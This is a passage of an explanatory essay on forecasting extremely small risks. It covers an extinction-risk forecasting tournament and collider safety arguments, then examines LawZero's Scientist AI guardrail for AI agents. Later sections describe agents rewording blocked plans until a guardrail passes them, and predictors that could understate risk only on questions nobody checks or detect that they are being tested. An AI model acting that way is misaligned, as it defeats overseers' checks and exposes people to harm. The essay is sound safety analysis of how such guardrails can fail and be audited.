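The tournament also asked about nearer events, in the hope that accuracy on those would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

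This is weak evidence that no link exists. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure one person's skill well, and the noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Most individuals also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who dismisses every unusual event looks accurate on such questions for years. That habit may not help in forecasting extinction, which would be a break from the usual pattern.

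Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, far more than humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters. But the four outcomes all depend on how fast AI improves, so they provide little more evidence than one outcome would. They also test forecasts of AI capabilities, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill everyone.

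In 2023 the institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to look for events before 2100 that would change their minds. The worried half put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical half put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. Karger said in the interview that learning the answer to the best question resolving by 2030 would be expected to narrow their 25-point gap by only about one point. One reason is that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

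Longer records exist for a few subjects. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every subject. This gives some reason to listen to specialists about slow changes in their own field. However, human extinction has no record to check forecasts against, whereas countries acquire nuclear weapons often enough to leave one.

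The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

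The forecasts also depend on how the researchers ask for them. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then asked the same group to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them the odds of about ten other events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) or a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

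| Event by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change had the larger effect.

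The lower forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. When the institute removed the smallest of the example probabilities, several respondents chose the smallest one that remained, so they may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely. Experts also put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, or about 1 in 13 million by 2100. Such an impact might not kill everyone, but a forecast of 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause leaves little probability for nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

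Asking for percentages probably inflates forecasts of very unlikely events, since people are used to seeing percentages between 1 and 99. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Language models also overestimated rare events in the simulated cities. Other people round down to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports between five and ten forecasts of exactly zero on each of four extinction questions in the tournament, most of them from superforecasters. Some of these forecasters may have been certain, and others may have meant one in a million.

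As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Many of them had thought about these probabilities before, so the effect may be smaller for them. Even an effect a thousand times smaller, a factor of 750, would reduce the experts' 6% to less than 0.01%.

Researchers can test how the format of a question affects estimates of small probabilities by using questions with known answers, such as how many Americans die each year from bee stings. Karger describes early results from a few hundred people in which some formats produced more accurate estimates than others. Such tests could identify a better format, but people who estimate bee sting deaths well may still be wrong about extinction, for which they have no statistics to recall.

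### When the calculation may be wrong

Some estimates of catastrophic risk come from calculations instead of surveys, and these can be far smaller. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

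Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, so the reader should put the total just above that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the calculation more precise can't reduce the total below one in a million. Laboratory error limits the weight of a DNA match in the same way.

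A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Experts make mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

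The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and stars would explode more often than they do if these collisions were dangerous.

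The argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster given an error were 1 in 1,000, the risk would be three in a million per year, or 1,500 times the published limit.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case, which relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see a long record of survival even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. This supports the claim by Ord and colleagues about how often safety arguments contain flaws. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is a reason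 to keep the estimated risk given a flaw, P(X | not A), low.

The weakest part of the method is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody has data on it. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they think it would be bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist could answer that a 0.15% chance of the collider destroying the Earth seems far too high even without the safety report, and the formula can't be used to settle the disagreement.

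*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The overall risk could be that low only if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, were also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

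Independent arguments help more than extra precision. The written safety analysis gave three arguments: tiny black holes would evaporate; any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge and so be stopped inside the Earth or other bodies; and dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, the chance of all three failing is at least 1 in 10,000.

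Ord and colleagues apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### Why lottery odds need no correction

Some tiny probabilities are nevertheless well founded. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an online essay, gives the example of Bob, who has entered a lottery with a billion players. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning is about one in a billion whether or not the usual model of lotteries is right. Raising the estimate to one in a million would be incoherent, because the same correction would apply to every player and the lottery would have a thousand winners on average.

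Other extreme probabilities rest on proof. *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* argues that we can be that certain 53 is prime, against the objection that nobody could make 10,000 equally confident statements and be wrong only once. Someone making that many statements would soon run out of easy ones, but that doesn't weaken the case that 53 is prime, which anyone can check by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

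Forecasters can't support a probability of extinction caused by AI by counting equally likely outcomes or checking a short proof. Suppose someone's reasoning leads to the public's figure of 1 in 30 million, but they accept a 1 in 10 chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case they would put the risk at 1%. Their overall estimate should be about 0.1%, which is 30,000 times higher. The same correction hardly affects the tournament's main disagreement, between superforecasters at 1% and experts at 6%. A superforecaster who accepts a 1 in 10 chance that the experts' figure is right instead should move only to 1.5%.

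## A guardrail that blocks actions by their predicted probability of harm

When a guardrail blocks an AI agent's action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm. An AI agent carries out tasks by running code, sending messages or using other tools, and a guardrail can stop an action before the agent takes it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a guardrail that estimates each action's probability of causing harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Most actions are harmless, so nearly every action the guardrail allows will have an extremely low probability of harm, such as less than one in a million.

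Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build Scientist AI, a predictor for this purpose. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The evidence so far consists of mathematical arguments, a small experiment and other researchers' tests of guardrails built from ordinary language models.

### A predictor without goals

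Language models learn from human writing and from users' approval, and LawZero worries that both can teach them goals that nobody intended. A model with such goals might understate the risk of an action that served those goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two precautions. Most text enters the training data only as a record that someone made a claim, so the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true instead of learning to repeat it. Training also rewards the predictor only for how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, not for the effects of its answers.

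In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing this answer, the surrounding program queries the predictor for the probability of harm if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. If the predicted risk from releasing the answer is 30%, the program withholds it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the rule using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. A rise from one in a billion to two in a billion counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 18%, so the rule works only if the predictor's tiny probabilities are roughly right in relative terms.

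### The most cautious plausible theory

A predictor may not know which of several theories of the world is true, and the theories may disagree about an action's risk. Averaging their forecasts can understate the risk if the true theory is one of the few that predict harm. Using the highest forecast avoids this, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest forecast among the theories that remain plausible given the data.

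To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk then never exceeds the highest risk among the theories kept, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

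The proof resembles the argument about betting against a forecaster. Data generated by the true theory can lower that theory's posterior by chance, but the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times the prior, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

The choice of α matters a great deal at extreme probabilities. Suppose three theories assess one action:

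| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a billion |
| B | 9.9% | 1 in a million |
| C | 0.1% | 10% |

The average risk is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from theory C. If α is 1%, the guardrail drops C and reports a risk of one in a million, a hundredth of the average. Lowering α to 0.05% makes it keep C and report 10%. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, a guarantee that holds with 99% probability would require an α below one in 100 million, so the guardrail would have to consider some very unlikely theories.

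Even then, the bound has a 1% chance of failing, far larger than a risk of one in a billion. As with a flawed safety argument, the overall risk depends on what happens if the bound fails. Reducing the bound's chance of failing to one in a billion would require an α below 10⁻¹⁵.

The bound also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that someone has defined harm, and that the guardrail can calculate each theory's probability exactly. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate these probabilities. The paper has a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed source, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data. An agent's observations also aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

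### Slot machines that explode

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues tests the idea on a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine's average payout depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 possible theories. The agent favours machines it expects to pay well, but an unusually high payout causes an explosion and ends the game. A game lasts at most 25 moves, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with several guardrails and thresholds.

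The cautious guardrail blocked almost every move when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. As α approached 1, it blocked few moves and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk across theories. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability in this game, the proof requires an α below about 0.005%, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious.

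Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions with a 10% threshold. If every move carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 moves is 93%. A threshold for single actions therefore doesn't limit the risk of a whole deployment. At one in a billion per action, the total risk is about 0.1% over a million actions and about 63% over a billion. Explosions in the game were common enough to count, so the experiment provides little evidence about thresholds as low as one in a billion.

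### What LawZero's safety case leaves out

The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues addresses the worry that training might produce a predictor that hides danger. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Their main theorem is

probability of training a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group untrained predictors by how well each fits the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors.

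The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. Suppose the chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them, and 1% of predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in 1,000 had it, the share would be one in 1,000.

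The safety case does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing. It also measures danger by the probabilities of an ideal reasoner with the same data, which might also miss a hazard. So even if the theorem's assumptions hold, a guardrail's estimate of one in a billion could be a thousand times too low, with no deception involved. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

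A separate part of the paper argues that false confidence becomes rare as training continues. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the ideal reasoner's on nearly all the questions it will face in use. Ruling out a forecast below one in a billion when the ideal forecast is above two in a billion requires the gap between them to shrink below one in a billion. The predictor may still be overconfident on a small share of questions, and an agent may find those questions.

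### Five harmful actions in a million

Suppose agents propose a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk of one in a million or more. It estimates a 1% risk for each of 10,000 actions and blocks them, including 95 of the harmful ones. It estimates a risk of one in two million for each of the other 990,000 and lets them through, including the remaining five harmful ones.

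| | Actions | Harmful actions forecast | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10,000 | 100 | 95 |
| Passed | 990,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100.5 | 100 |

The actions the guardrail passed were about five times as risky as the threshold permits and ten times as risky as it forecast. Its overall calibration still looks excellent, because it forecast 100.5 harmful actions and there were 100, and its expected calibration error is about a thousandth of a percentage point.

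The totals also count every harmful action equally, although one might delete a file and another might kill someone. Höltgen proves that forecasts correctly predict total losses if they are calibrated separately for each size of loss. For a guardrail, this would mean checking calibration separately for the worst harms, which are the rarest.

In practice nobody would have the complete table. Blocked actions never happen, so nobody can observe whether they would have caused harm, and harm from the actions that passed may appear late or go unnoticed. This is verification bias again, though in breast screening the missing outcomes are mostly for women who tested negative.

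### An agent that keeps trying

The figure of five misses is based on agents proposing each action once. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of safety in agents that operate computers, a blocked agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action. This helps an agent that made an innocent mistake, but it also lets an agent search for actions whose probability of harm the guardrail underestimates.

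The guardrail in the example misses 5% of harmful actions. Suppose an agent rewords a blocked plan, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If agents did this with all 100 harmful plans, about 64 would pass instead of five, and the risk among passed actions would be about 64 times the permitted level. Agents that are only trying to finish their tasks, with no aim of causing harm, will also keep trying until something passes.

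Real attempts would not be independent. A guardrail that recognized the plan might reject every version, while an agent that learned from each explanation might need only a few attempts. Either way, a calibration record from ordinary proposals doesn't apply to proposals that an agent has selected for their low risk scores. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

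### Tests of guardrails that forecast harm

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's action. If the model predicts a violation of the safety rules, the guardrail blocks the action and the agent revises it. These are the results for four agents on office-style computer tasks, scored from 0 to 100:

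| Agent | Safety, no guardrail | Safety, guardrail | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four agents, but token use was about six times as high. In simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

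The gains on computer tasks do not show that the forecasts were good. When the researchers gave Qwen's guardrail inverted forecasts, its safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real ones, while its completion score fell to 13.7. The safety score can rise this way because an agent that gets little done breaks few rules. Accuracy was also misleading, as in breast screening, because most actions were safe. Predictors often caught a smaller share of risky actions when they had to predict several steps ahead.

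In one case, an agent went ahead without checking further after a forecast of zero risk. A wrong forecast can therefore make an agent less cautious than it would have been without a forecast. Violations were common in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about risks of one in a million, and Scientist AI has a different design. But any guardrail that relies on forecasts will need tests of whether the forecasts improve safety.

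### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted them to study whether anyone could show such reliability. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running continuously.

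*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) adds that engineers still could not soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software went into operation.

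One proposed way around this was to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours and fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a billion hours. But the teams can make the same mistakes or work from the same faulty specification. If a shared flaw makes all three fail together once in a million hours, the combined system fails at least that often. Ruling out such a flaw takes about as much testing as checking the combined system directly.

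Regulators approved such software anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety level but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

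AI agents can build up experience faster than aircraft. If a company's agents took ten million actions a day, they would take three billion in 300 days. Judging whether each action had caused harm would be harder than accumulating the actions, and the company might replace the agents or the guardrail before the count was complete.

### Adding other evidence to a clean record

Engineers also have evidence from design reviews, proofs and earlier systems. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and others later developed, combines this evidence with a record of failure-free operation. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a system has no dangerous flaw. The method then assumes the most pessimistic set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement.

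Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a guardrail never passes a harmful action. If it does pass them, at an unknown rate p, then after n harmless actions the chance that the next one is harmful is

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A high rate would probably have shown itself already, and a very low rate poses little danger. The worst case lies in between, at a rate of roughly 1/n. With θ at 90% and a million harmless actions, the chance that the next action is harmful is at most about 1 in 25 million. To bring it down to one in a billion, the assessor needs:

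| Initial confidence in a flawless guardrail | Harmless actions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |

Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would need about a billion, as the juror Alice did with DNA evidence.

The saving comes almost entirely from the belief that the guardrail may be flawless, which is hard to justify for a system that works with probabilities. If the assessor is instead 90% sure that the rate is below one in ten billion, it takes about 830 million harmless actions in the worst case to become 95% sure that it is below one in a billion. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the rate is below one in a billion, and knows nothing more, the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however many harmless actions are recorded. This is because the true rate could be just above one in a billion, which would produce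 almost the same record as a rate just below it.

A safety case like LawZero's might supply the initial confidence, but it doesn't give a numerical value for it. According to the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Testers could search for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

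### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Even a long record of good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the subject. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about it can pass the standard calibration test in the long run, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

The random choice matters because an opponent could exploit predictable forecasts. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. A forecaster whose numbers are predictable will be badly calibrated. But if the forecaster picks at random between 49% and 51%, and the weather can't depend on the pick, the opponent can no longer ensure that the weather contradicts the forecast. The forecaster can then use past errors to decide how often to pick each number.

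In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a wide class of tests. Suppose a test uses only a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and anyone who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass it, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows only the test can almost certainly pass it too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a strategy for doing so is easy to compute, and it doesn't apply when the tester can rule out some patterns of outcomes in advance.

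Banks forecast a loss level that their actual losses should exceed in only a small share of weeks, such as 5%. *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates* (Davis, 2014) shows that a simple feedback rule can produce forecasts of this kind for the British FTSE 100 share index that easily pass tests of calibration and independence. For example, a rule could raise the forecast by 19 units after each week in which losses exceed it and lower it by one unit after every other week. The forecast stays level in the long run only if losses exceed it in 5% of weeks, so the rule produces the right frequency without any knowledge of markets.

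A guardrail that gave every action in the earlier example a risk of 1 in 10,000 could also be calibrated without distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones. Overseers can detect this by comparing its log score with another guardrail's on the same actions, but only if they know the outcomes.

### Questions that nobody can check

Overseers can quickly learn whether a command deleted the wrong files, but they may never learn whether a published research summary helped someone build a weapon years later. If they test a guardrail only on harms they can check quickly, they have to assume that its calibration carries over to harms they may never find out about.

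An honest predictor may fail here because it has had no feedback on such questions and has learned less about them. A more serious problem arises if the predictor can distinguish the questions people will check from the rest. Two predictors could give identical, well-calibrated answers to a million checkable questions, while on the others one reports its best estimate and the other divides every risk by 1,000. No test on the checkable questions can distinguish the two predictors, and training on those questions doesn't favor the honest one.

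The second predictor needn't have a goal. Training may have taught it to answer questions with recorded answers one way and all others another way, such as by repeating what people usually say. Scientist AI separates facts from claims, which is meant to prevent this. To explain why someone made a claim, the predictor must consider whether the claim is true, so it practices judging truth even where nobody has recorded the answer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) treat the transfer of this skill to the predictor's own answers as an assumption to test, and acknowledge that a predictor might still have knowledge that its answers don't reveal.

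The definition of harm creates a related problem. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when someone records it fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct, but they disagree about an action that causes harm and also deletes the record. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest counting tampering with the records as a harm. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories and could then block the first attempt at such an action.

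A predictor might also detect a test from changes in its own internal activity. Researchers at LawZero altered the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a text. The models could often identify the affected sentence with perfect accuracy. One alteration imitated dropout, a training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to detect that it is in training. The experiment doesn't show that models do this or that they change their forecasts as a result.

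### What less skilled overseers can do

Random audits address the transfer problem most directly. After the guardrail gives its forecasts, overseers choose cases at random and investigate each one as thoroughly as needed to establish what the action would do, for example by running it in a sealed copy of the system. If the predictor can't predict which cases they will choose, its record on them is representative of its performance on all the cases that an audit could settle. Audits can't check its forecasts on questions that no investigation can settle.

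Random audits take a lot of labour when failures are rare. In the earlier example, auditing 10,000 passed actions gives only a 5% chance of including one of the five harmful ones, and at half an hour per action it would take one person about three years. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires auditing about 450,000 actions, and more if the auditors sometimes fail to recognise harm. Overseers could audit more of the actions that could have serious consequences, but they would still need to audit some at random in case the guardrail has misjudged which those are. Checking single actions also misses harm that develops over several steps. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox and gave the results to Qwen's guardrail, but safety violations still occurred later in the tasks.

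A register of forecasts and outcomes costs less per case. The operator records every forecast before the outcome is known, including forecasts for blocked actions, and adds any harm that comes to light later. Storing the records is cheap, but following up cases for years is expensive, and companies may hesitate to record evidence against themselves. A register can reveal a bad guardrail, although it can't confirm a risk of one in a billion. Suppose the claimed harm rate is one in a million and a sceptic bets that it is five in a million. If the sceptic is right, the stake will grow 20-fold after about 740,000 actions on average, including three or four harmful ones. It would take longer if some harm went unnoticed.

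Overseers can also lower the threshold to allow for the predictor's errors. This helps if the guardrail tends to rate harmful actions just below the original threshold, but it also blocks more harmless actions, so less useful work gets done. It doesn't stop a harmful action that the guardrail rates at one in a trillion. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the predictor has misunderstood an action, and that one in ten misunderstood actions is harmful. The risk is then at least one in a million, however small the predicted probability. An overseer who requires a risk of at most one in a billion would have to block every action until the chance of misunderstanding fell.

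Preferring reversible actions reduces the damage from errors that nobody can predict. An agent can move files to an archive instead of deleting them, delay a payment for a day or release an update to a few users first. If people could notice and undo four of the five harmful actions in the example, only one would cause lasting harm. These precautions slow the work, take extra storage and require staff to watch for problems during the delay. Some actions, such as publishing instructions for a weapon, can't be undone. Someone has to judge which actions are reversible, and the predictor may be wrong about that too.

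Irreversible actions could require approval from a person or a separate system. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. If 1% of the million actions were irreversible, people would have to review 10,000. Reviewers less skilled than the predictor would miss some of the dangers it missed, especially if they relied on its explanations. A second check helps most when it uses different information from the predictor. For example, a fixed limit on spending or laboratory access applies whatever probability of harm the predictor assigns to an action.
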